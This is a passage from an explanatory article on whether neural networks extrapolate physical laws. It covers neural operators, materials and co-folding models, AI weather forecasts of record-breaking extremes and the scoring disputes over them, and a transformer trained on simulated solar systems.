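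Networks built from other types of unit extrapolate differently. Networks of squaring units can extrapolate x² well with two layers, but not with four. Networks of units that level off at high values can extrapolate a function that levels off in the same way. These successes depend on a designer choosing a unit that resembles the function being learned.

Designers can deliberately build the nonlinear step of a task into a neural network, so that it has only a linear step left to learn. For example, the standard method for finding the shortest route through a road network updates each junction repeatedly: for every neighbouring junction, it adds the neighbour's current distance from the start to the length of the connecting road, then keeps the smallest total. A neural network with "take the smallest" built in only has to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that such a network extrapolated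 well, while one that summed over the neighbours did not.

Their experiment with gravity bears more directly on laws. They trained networks to predict how several bodies move from the bodies' masses, positions and velocities, and the networks did poorly with masses and distances outside the training range. The researchers then gave the network another input for each pair of bodies: the other body's mass times the difference in their positions, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left little more than a sum to learn, and extrapolation improved significantly. The added input is Newton's law of gravitation without its constant, so the improvement is better evidence of the researchers' knowledge than of any discovery by the network.

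### Neural operators on withheld conditions

Many physical laws take the form of partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. A conventional solver solves each case separately. A neural operator is a surrogate model that learns the map from inputs, such as a fluid's initial state, to solutions.

*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known design. Each layer splits the incoming field into waves of different lengths, discards all but the longest, multiplies those by learned numbers, and adds them back together. It then adds the output of a simpler transformation applied at each point and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Training requires solved examples but not the equation. On a 256 by 256 grid, the network produced a solution in 0.005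 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the paper's conventional solver.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), puts the error of Fourier neural operators at about 1–2% for interpolation and 10–20% for extrapolation. The basis for these figures is weak. The survey discloses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated its core content and that humans checked it afterwards. It cites only the 2020 Fourier neural operator paper for both figures, but the main results listed in that paper don't compare one network's error inside and outside its training range. They give an error below 1% for one fluid and 8% for a fluid with a tenth of the viscosity, which are two separate learning problems, one harder than the other.

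Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, measured the errors directly and found them to be much larger. Shi trained networks on a stirred two-dimensional fluid with a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at about 10,000. Each network received ten frames of the flow and had to predict the next ten, one after another. Shi also tried methods with no learned rule of motion. The simplest finds the stored frame most like the current one and copies what came after it.

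| Method | Error at ten times the training Reynolds number |
|---|---|
| Assume that the flow stays as it is | 61.1% |
| Fourier neural operator | 46.7% |
| Copy what followed the nearest stored frame | 41.0% |
| Find the nearest frame using a learned description, and borrow the change that followed it | 38.3% |
| U-Net (a network that processes the flow at several scales) | 34.7% |

Pure retrieval beat the trained operator. The U-Net beat retrieval, but its accuracy on the flow it was trained on did not predict its accuracy on the new one. In one run, longer training cut its error at the training Reynolds number from 3.3% to 1.5%, while its error at the new one stayed at 33.9%.

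A low error on a withheld regime is therefore hard to interpret without a copying method for comparison. *Advectra* (2026) reports that its network predicts the flow around aircraft wings at withheld Reynolds numbers more accurately than strong rival networks. The paper takes this as a sign that the network has learned features that carry over between regimes. It may have, but a method that only copies would also have beaten a strong rival on Shi's benchmark.

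Shi's comparison has limits. It uses a single benchmark, the U-Net had about 17 times as many parameters as the Fourier operator, and the advantage of borrowing stored changes disappeared at a Reynolds number of 100,000. It is also a harsh test of whether the networks learned laws, because all the training data came from one viscosity. As with pendulums on Earth, the networks could not learn from such data what viscosity does. A conventional solver would also go wrong if the viscosity changed and nobody updated its settings.

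Some of the error came from the length of the forecast. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors compound. When Shi let the best retrieval method search with the true current state instead of its own last prediction, its error fell from 38.3% to 26.5%. The borrowed changes then pointed in roughly the right direction throughout, but averaged only 41% of the true size because the flow fluctuates more strongly at the higher Reynolds number. This compounding makes later times hard to predict even when the regime stays the same, and may partly explain why the alloy network described earlier became less accurate after the end of its training period.

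Smaller steps outside the training range tend to cause smaller errors. *Neural-POD* (2026) describes a network that generates the basic patterns from which a flow can be assembled. The network was trained on viscosities from 0.005 to 0.01, and its patterns still matched the reference ones at 0.004. *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports a test that shifted the values at the edge of the region step by step while keeping the equation the same. The error grew smoothly in both directions, but it grew substantially even for modest shifts. A solver would have needed only the new edge values to handle the same shifts.

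A network can do better if it receives examples from the new system. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a network that turns coarse solutions, which take little compute, into accurate ones. For each family of equations, its training set contained 70 versions with one coefficient between 0.5 and 2.0. Given five solved examples from a version outside that range, the network stayed accurate on a sixth case. Examples from the wrong system raised the error to 11.5%, which shows that the network uses them. But five solved examples and a coarse solution contain a good deal of the new system's physics, so this is an easier test than one in which the network receives no information about the new system.

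Evaluators can also withhold frequencies. The forcing is whatever drives a system, such as a source of heat, and mathematicians can break it down into broad components and finely rippled ones. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, worked out exactly how the error depends on these components for Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature that a heat source produces. The true solution divides each component by a number λ, which is larger for finer ripples. Their learned operator multiplies each component by a number h(λ), which ought to equal 1/λ. The squared error, measured by the gradient of the solution, is the sum over all components of

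λ × (1/λ − h(λ))² × f²,

where f is the strength of that component in the forcing.

Suppose that after training, h is exactly right at λ = 1 but is 0.02 instead of 0.01 at λ = 100. If a typical training case has strength 1 in the first component and 0.01 in the second, the relative error is 0.01%, which is too small to notice. For a forcing made entirely of the second component, the relative error is 100%. The law, "divide by λ", is the same in both cases, but the operator has only a curve fitted to 1/λ, which the training data barely constrained at high frequencies. The same weakness may well affect most other neural operators, but their form is rarely simple enough to calculate the error this way.

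### What built-in physics repairs

Physics-informed training scores a network on how closely its output matches solved examples and how closely that output satisfies the governing equation. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) applies this to a stirred fluid. Solved examples on a coarse grid can't show fine ripples, but the training program can check the equation on a finer grid. The network reproduced frequencies that none of its examples contained.

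The equation can fill gaps in the data, but only where the training program checks it. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function and doesn't use the equation to make predictions. The penalty did nothing to make the network right at viscosities where the program never checked the equation, and any viscosity where it did check was no longer withheld. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that networks trained this way have "essentially no extrapolation capability without retraining" when the parameters change.

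Knowing the equation also helps users catch bad predictions. *Interpolating Neural Operator (INO)* (2026) presents an operator that learns from the equation without any solved examples. A user can compute an upper limit on a prediction's error by substituting the prediction back into the equation, without knowing the true solution. This limit remains valid outside the training range. A separate check on the input can send unfamiliar cases to a conventional solver, which makes the operator safer to use, although the solver does the extrapolation in those cases.

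Rowan makes a much stronger claim, that a model can generalise outside its training region only if its mathematical form includes the true equation and the data are enough to determine its constants. Rowan illustrates this with four models of a steady reaction–diffusion equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases. One model has the correct equation with two unknown constants, and another selects terms from a list that includes the correct ones. Both remained accurate outside the training range. A third model replaces the equation's terms with a neural network and then solves the resulting equation, and the fourth is a neural operator. Both fitted the training range but failed outside it. Rowan concludes that modellers have to build generalisation in, because no amount of data can teach it. Rowan does not prove this, and argues only that a model of the wrong form would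 need extraordinary luck to generalise.

The claim is probably too strong. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, proved that suitable networks can extrapolate certain functions without containing their equations, with an error that shrinks towards zero as noise-free training examples accumulate. The functions have to be extremely smooth, and the requirement tightens with distance. Suppose the test widens the range of every input by a factor ω. For the error to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m with m examples, one of the theorem's conditions is

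(ζ³ − 1) × B < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

where B measures how roughly the function may vary across its inputs and ε is a fixed allowance. If the range widens by a quarter, ζ is 2 and B has to be below ε/7. If it widens by two thirds, ζ is 3 and B has to be below ε/26. In an experiment with fluid flow, the error of a Fourier neural operator on shifted inputs kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than its error on familiar inputs.

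However, a smooth curve can extrapolate well without containing any physics, as the one through the pendulum periods did to 90 degrees. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable family of networks exists, which may not be the family that people train. And many changes of regime, such as freezing, are not smooth. Rowan may be right about those, but for gentle changes a good fit can predict well without the equation.

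### Materials and molecules

Chemistry often has no single quantity like viscosity to withhold, so researchers withhold groups of materials. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests on three databases of computed crystal properties. In a typical test, they removed every material containing a certain element, trained a model on the rest, and had it predict the energy of forming the removed materials from their elements.

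The models did surprisingly well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. These scores may not mean that the models had learned general laws of chemical bonding, because withheld materials can still resemble the training data. When the researchers looked at where each withheld material fell in the network's internal representation of materials, 76% of those containing magnesium were in regions that the training data covered well, because the training data still included elements chemically similar to magnesium.

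By contrast, 87% of the materials containing oxygen in the same database fell outside the covered region, and the network scored close to 0 on them. The results for hydrogen and fluorine were similarly poor. The network consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds but ranked them fairly well. More training data didn't help with such elements and could increase the error. When the researchers expanded the training set for the hydrogen test from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold.

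Results depended heavily on how the inputs represented each element. Most of the models received each element as a set of properties, such as its position in the periodic table, which places a withheld element between its neighbours. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals received each element only as a symbol. It did well on familiar elements but performed worst in most of the tests with a withheld element. As with gravity, some of the apparent extrapolation came from knowledge that people had built into the inputs.

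Other researchers had claimed that the ability to generalize to materials with five or more elements, after training only on simpler ones, emerges in large networks. Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that 92% of the test materials were inside the region covered by the training data, so the test measured interpolation.

Drug researchers face the same problem with co-folding models, which predict the structure of the complex formed when a small molecule binds to a protein. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that compares accuracy on test complexes with different degrees of similarity to the training data. Accuracy fell with similarity, as one would expect if the models rely heavily on stored examples. But unfamiliar complexes might also be inherently harder to predict, so the decline isn't conclusive.

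In the same year, Masters and colleagues kept the resemblance but mutated the binding sites of proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind. The models often still put the ligand in its old place. This is closer to a test of dependence, because the mutations should have changed the answer. One possible defence of the models is that they have to put the ligand somewhere and have learned almost entirely from ligands that do bind. It might therefore be fairer to judge a model's confidence score than the position alone. If the confidence also stays high after the mutation, that defence fails.

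### What evaluators can withhold

What a test withholds from training determines which explanations it can rule out. Withholding a whole equation is not always the most demanding choice, because the training set may still contain each of its terms. *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* (2025) describes networks trained on four equations and tested on a fifth, Burgers' equation. Burgers' equation has one term in which a wave carries itself along and another in which it spreads out. In the training set, the first term also occurs in the Korteweg–de Vries equation and the second in the advection–diffusion equation. Success would show that a network can recombine familiar terms, which is valuable, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar one.

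| What evaluators withhold | What success can show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of cases | The model interpolates | Near-copies in the training data |
| A range of one physical quantity | The model's rule holds beyond the data | A smooth continuation, or rescaling of a stored case |
| Forcing or boundary frequencies | The model treats fine detail correctly | Training that checked the equation at those frequencies |
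| Later times | Small errors don't build up | A system that settles down or repeats itself |
| An element or a family of molecules | Chemical knowledge carries over | Close relatives in the training data |
| An entire equation | The model can combine known terms | Every term appearing in some training equation |

Weather researchers withhold events from training by strength, which is one way of withholding a physical quantity. Evaluators can also withhold a combination of quantities, such as the high temperature and high density of a hot, dense gas, while keeping each quantity within its usual range.

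A test's position along the range matters as much as what it withholds. The pendulum curve nearly matches the true law at 90 degrees but is far from it at 170, so only the wider swing can distinguish the two. Evaluators can work out in advance what copying and smooth continuation would predict, then place the test where both predictions are clearly wrong.

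## Weather models and events stronger than any in their training data

Weather forecasting suits tests of this kind because the training data are mostly public, researchers can measure the strength of storms and heatwaves and withhold the strongest from training, and physics-based models provide a comparison. AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based model. They now match or beat physics-based models on most measures of average accuracy, but they may have learned only how storms behave at the strengths found in their training data.

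### Training without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class of hurricanes and typhoons, after training only on weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, a model related to the Fourier neural operator. It takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe, predicts their values six hours later, and uses its own output as the input for the next step.

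The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the training data. Because losing that much data might itself worsen the forecasts, they made another training set by removing a random quarter of the data and keeping all the strong storms. For two more sets, they removed strong storms only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks, each from a different random starting point, on each of these four sets and on the full data.

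The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The researchers started each network from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data or the random selection predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen again, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

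The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted the first day's intensification with some skill, but the predicted intensification then slowed sharply near that pressure. When the forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, they predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

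The usual scores did not reveal this problem. Networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as those trained with them at forecasting global weather, tropical weather, storm paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

How the researchers removed the storms may have made the failure somewhat worse. Part of the training involves forecasting two steps ahead, so they also had to remove the two samples before each drop below 988 hPa. The storms left near that threshold were not about to cross it, so the networks could have learned that storms stop strengthening there. Any historical record has a milder form of this bias, since its strongest storm also stopped strengthening. The experiment covers only one model because retraining newer ones takes much more computation. Sun and colleagues expect similar models to fail in the same way, but they didn't test any.

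### Extrapolation and transfer between places

The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better. For Category 5 storms in that ocean, they always predicted that the storm would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data.

This contrast shows that FourCastNet could transfer what it learned about strong storms from one region to another, but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. A network trained without the Atlantic's strong storms can still learn from the Pacific's, while one trained without any strong storms has to extrapolate from weak ones. In both cases an Atlantic hurricane may be stronger than any Atlantic storm in the training data, but only in the second is it stronger than every tropical storm in the training data.

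Transfer between regions is still an achievement, because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly contain the location, and the model could have tied each kind of storm to the place where it occurred. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues interpret the transfer as a sign that the model learned structures that different regions share.

The training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but low pressure alone was not enough for transfer. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Low pressure also goes with strong wind much more reliably in the tropics. As with the hot, dense gas of the previous section, the training data may contain each value but not the combination.

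An AI weather model can seem to extrapolate from weaker storms when it has learned from similar storms in other regions, so tests need to check the training data for the whole world. On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The storm's rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for the region, yet the AI model GraphCast predicted it eight days ahead. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI models had extrapolated from weaker storms. They attribute the success to transfer from similar storms in other regions, which they call "translocation".

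*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for StormGen, a model that generates sequences of rainfall. StormGen's developers withheld from training the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still generated many storms in that range. However, they gave it the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and set it to generate extreme storms. StormGen can evidently produce storms beyond its training range, but this test does not show whether it can predict which storms will become extreme, which forecasters also need to know.

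### The dispute over records

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most researchers instead test existing models on events that broke records after the training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a place went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring places and times. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

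The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' predictions and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Co-author Sebastian Engelke says in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

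*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and reached a similar conclusion about record-breaking events, although only a handful of the studies covered them. The review left out preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal has accepted them. Several preprints from October 2026 challenge the conclusion. They object to how Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases, to the score they used, and to the data they treated as the truth.

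### The forecaster's dilemma

A made-up example illustrates the objection about test cases. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is the predictable part. Developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared error, which pushes their output towards this forecast.

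On days when the outcome was 3, the predictable part could have been 3 with no noise, 1.5 with noise of 1.5, or 0 with noise of 3. Large values are so rare in a bell curve that two moderate ones are much more likely than one large one, and on average the two parts contribute equally. The ideal forecast therefore averages 1.5 on those days, which is 1.5 too low. When the outcome was 4, it averages 2, which is 2 too low. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, much like the errors of the AI models, even though the ideal forecast uses everything that can be known in advance.

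The table compares the ideal forecast with the same forecast doubled and with a perfect simulation, which adds fresh random noise to the predictable part.

| Forecast | Average shortfall when the outcome is 3 | Average shortfall when the outcome is 4 | Mean squared error when the outcome is 3 | Mean squared error over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean forecast | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Ideal mean forecast, doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
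| Perfect simulation | 1.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 2 |

The doubled forecast scores better on the extreme days but has twice the error overall. It predicts values above 3 on 6.7% of days, although such values occur on only 1.7%. If examiners score only the days with extreme outcomes, a forecaster does best by exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The ideal mean forecast exceeds 3 on only 0.1% of days, so an examiner would also find that it predicts too few extremes.

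Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that, for any ideal mean forecast, the expected shortfall on outcomes above a threshold never shrinks as the threshold rises. They conclude that a growing shortfall is not by itself evidence of a structural limit.

But this doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, and the table shows that even a perfect simulation falls short by as much, on average, as the ideal mean forecast, because its fresh noise is as likely to lower the forecast as to raise it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's other simulations on more than 80% of heat records, whereas fresh noise would put it above on only about half. HRES must have had either extra information or a tendency to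 run warmer, so the paper's explanation for its advantage on records, that it isn't an average, can't be complete.

To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison on cases where the forecast, not the outcome, broke a record. HRES again did better. Selecting cases this way removes the reward for exaggeration, but it gives each model a different set of cases, and the result still depends on what the forecasts are checked against.

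### Scores that count false alarms

A better score for extremes includes the days when nothing extreme happened. It should also be a proper score, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true beliefs. The usual choice for extremes is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. For a heat record r, it is

∫ (P(z) − o(z))² dz, from z = r upwards,

where P(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will exceed z, and o(z) is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The record comes from historical data, so the outcome has no influence on which temperatures count.

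Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of reaching 42°C and will otherwise be 39°C. An honest forecaster gives a 20% probability of exceeding each threshold between 40°C and 42°C. The score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 if the temperature stays at 39°C and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 if it reaches 42°C.

| Forecast | Score at 39°C | Score at 42°C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 39°C | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
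| 20% chance of 42°C | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Certainly 42°C | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |

Forecasters get the best average score over all days by predicting what they actually expect. But if only the days that reached a record 42°C were scored, a forecaster who predicted 42°C every day would get a perfect score.

Scores that count false alarms can also be lopsided. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the first author of the disputed study, scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES generally won on record days alone. The AI models won at longer lead times under a threshold-weighted squared error on all days, but this error penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equal miss. If the record is 40°C, predicting 39°C before a 41°C day adds 1 point to the error, while predicting 41°C before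 a 39°C day adds 3.

HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the records it predicted didn't happen. Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, missed 73%, but only 29% of the records it predicted didn't happen. Which model is better depends partly on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a needless warning.

A weather model that understates extremes may still contain the information needed to predict them. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to correct each model's forecasts and convert them into probabilities before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then scored better than HRES in most settings, including at thresholds set by past records. The researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show the forecasts' potential,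 not what a user could have achieved at the time.

The choice of reference data can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked AI forecasts against ERA5 and HRES forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked both kinds of forecast against both references. In two-day forecasts of 2020 heat records, the typical error against ERA5 was 1.42 degrees for GraphCast and 2.27 for HRES. Against the operational analysis, the errors on the same cases were 1.40 for GraphCast and 0.87 for HRES. On observed wind records, HRES had the smaller error against both references, so that part of the original finding is more robust.

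### AI ensembles on records

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of possible futures, and the share of them that break a record is the forecast probability of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, did clearly worse.

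Some of these gains have little to do with predicting records. For WeatherNext 2, another Google model, about 99% of the improvement in heat forecasts two days ahead came from cases where no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it doesn't show that the model can forecast unprecedented heat. The results for cold are better evidence, because on cold extremes far beyond the old records, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

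Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in the same year and found that both clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when verified against the operational analysis. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%. This suggests that many of its misses came from systematic bias and too narrow a spread, though the AI ensembles still scored better on proper scoring rules after the correction.

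The results were less consistent when forecasts were scored against ERA5. ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles performed better there too.

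AI ensembles can therefore beat a leading physics-based ensemble on local heat records. But a temperature that breaks a local record can still be within the range of a global model's training data. In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time, which is common in southern Spain. A global model could forecast such a day by transfer from hotter regions, as FourCastNet did with storms in a new ocean. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend retraining experiments like the one with FourCastNet.

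The forecaster's dilemma is less of a problem for the FourCastNet result than for the comparison with HRES. All the networks had the same design and training method, and the researchers judged them on the same storms against the same reference. Any understatement caused by aiming at an average would affect all the networks, so it could not explain why the forecasts stalled only when the training data lacked strong tropical storms.

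### Lessons for tests of capability

Evaluators of language models can make the same mistake when they choose test cases by outcome. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt. An evaluator keeps the problems it solved, changes their numbers, and tests it again. Its score on them falls from 100% to 80%. The score would have fallen as much if the numbers had stayed the same, but the evaluator may take the drop as a sign of retrieval. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing problems before seeing any answers, or by rerunning the originals alongside the altered versions. Ran and colleagues found that the strongest models failed on 3% of altered problems, a rate small enough that ordinary unreliability might explain it.

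If the usual method fails on every problem in a test, a model that always avoids it will score well even if it can't tell when the method applies. The test also needs similar-looking problems on which the usual method works, and evaluators should count false alarms, where a model avoids the method on those problems.

It also helps to work out how an ideal solver would do on the same cases. For an exact calculation, an ideal solver scores 100%, and a program that solves the equations can stand in for it. If the task is to predict a noisy experiment's result, even an ideal solver will be wrong fairly often, and it will seem too cautious if the evaluator keeps only the surprising results. In the temperature example, an evaluator who expected perfect forecasts of extremes would have concluded that the ideal forecaster could not extrapolate.

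### Good forecasts that break a physical law

Even accurate forecasts of extreme events don't establish that a model has learned the governing equations. Sun and colleagues checked FourCastNet's storms against gradient-wind balance, a relation that holds approximately in tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g × (dZ/dr) = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around the centre, g the strength of gravity, and f a number that represents the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise about 5.4 metres for each kilometre away from the centre. A forecast contains both the wind and the pressure surface, so anyone can check whether they satisfy the equation.

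In ERA5, the wind and pressure obey the balance law. In FourCastNet's forecasts, they don't within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and the networks trained on the full data were no closer to the law, within the uncertainty, than those trained without strong storms. The full data did make the forecasts of Category 5 storms much more accurate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the networks trained without strong storms failed mainly because they lacked comparable examples, and that enforcing the balance might not have prevented this.

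This evidence covers one relation in one model, and a network could violate that relation near a storm's centre while capturing other parts of the dynamics. Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hakim and Masanam in which AI weather models predicted how the atmosphere responds to small, localised disturbances unlike any pattern in their training data. This experiment comes closer to testing dependence than a forecast of a record-breaking event does.

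## Accurate prediction without the governing law: the case of planetary orbits

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test than the atmosphere, because the governing law fits on one line and a simulation records every quantity in it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a pattern precise enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

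F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers falling stones, tides and spacecraft. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's pattern, something like Newton's law, or neither.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, and the training data listed their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, then trained the network on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one.

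The model predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth that of a method that repeats the last known position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of data for a new task. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and had it predict the force everywhere else. They had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. Earth's orbit is almost circular, so the correct force arrows there have nearly constant length and point at the Sun, but the network's arrows were badly wrong.

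In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance, r.

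For comparison, the researchers used a learner that received each system's true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions in all five samples. But the learner worked purely by retrieval. It found the two most similar cases in its data and returned a value based on their forces, and the tests used states close to stored ones. Recovering the right formula from a system's predictions therefore doesn't establish that the system derives those predictions from the formula. By the dependence standard, this learner follows Newton's law only where it has enough stored cases.

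The five formulas all came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so they are five poor summaries of a single complicated function. When predictions are inaccurate, a formula search partly fits the errors, so different samples give different formulas.

The comparison also favoured the lookup, which received the masses directly. A light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so even someone who knew Newton's law couldn't work out the strength of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the network had to memorise what these implied for each orbit. Its failures in two other tests are more convincing. It failed on the rescaled forces, where the planet's mass cancels out, and it failed again when the researchers retrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose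 motions should reveal both masses. The fitted formula in the second test was m₁/eʳ.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on one quantity such as force. In their inductive bias probe, they fine-tune a network on many small invented tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the system, then examine how the network extends each task to new cases. If the network has learned to track the state, its answers there should depend on the state too.

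The simplest version has a limited number of states and two answers, 0 and 1. Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. Each task randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each position. The table shows three imaginary networks' answers for those sequences, in that order, after fine-tuning on four tasks.

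| What the network's answers depend on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 pairs | 4 of 8 pairs |
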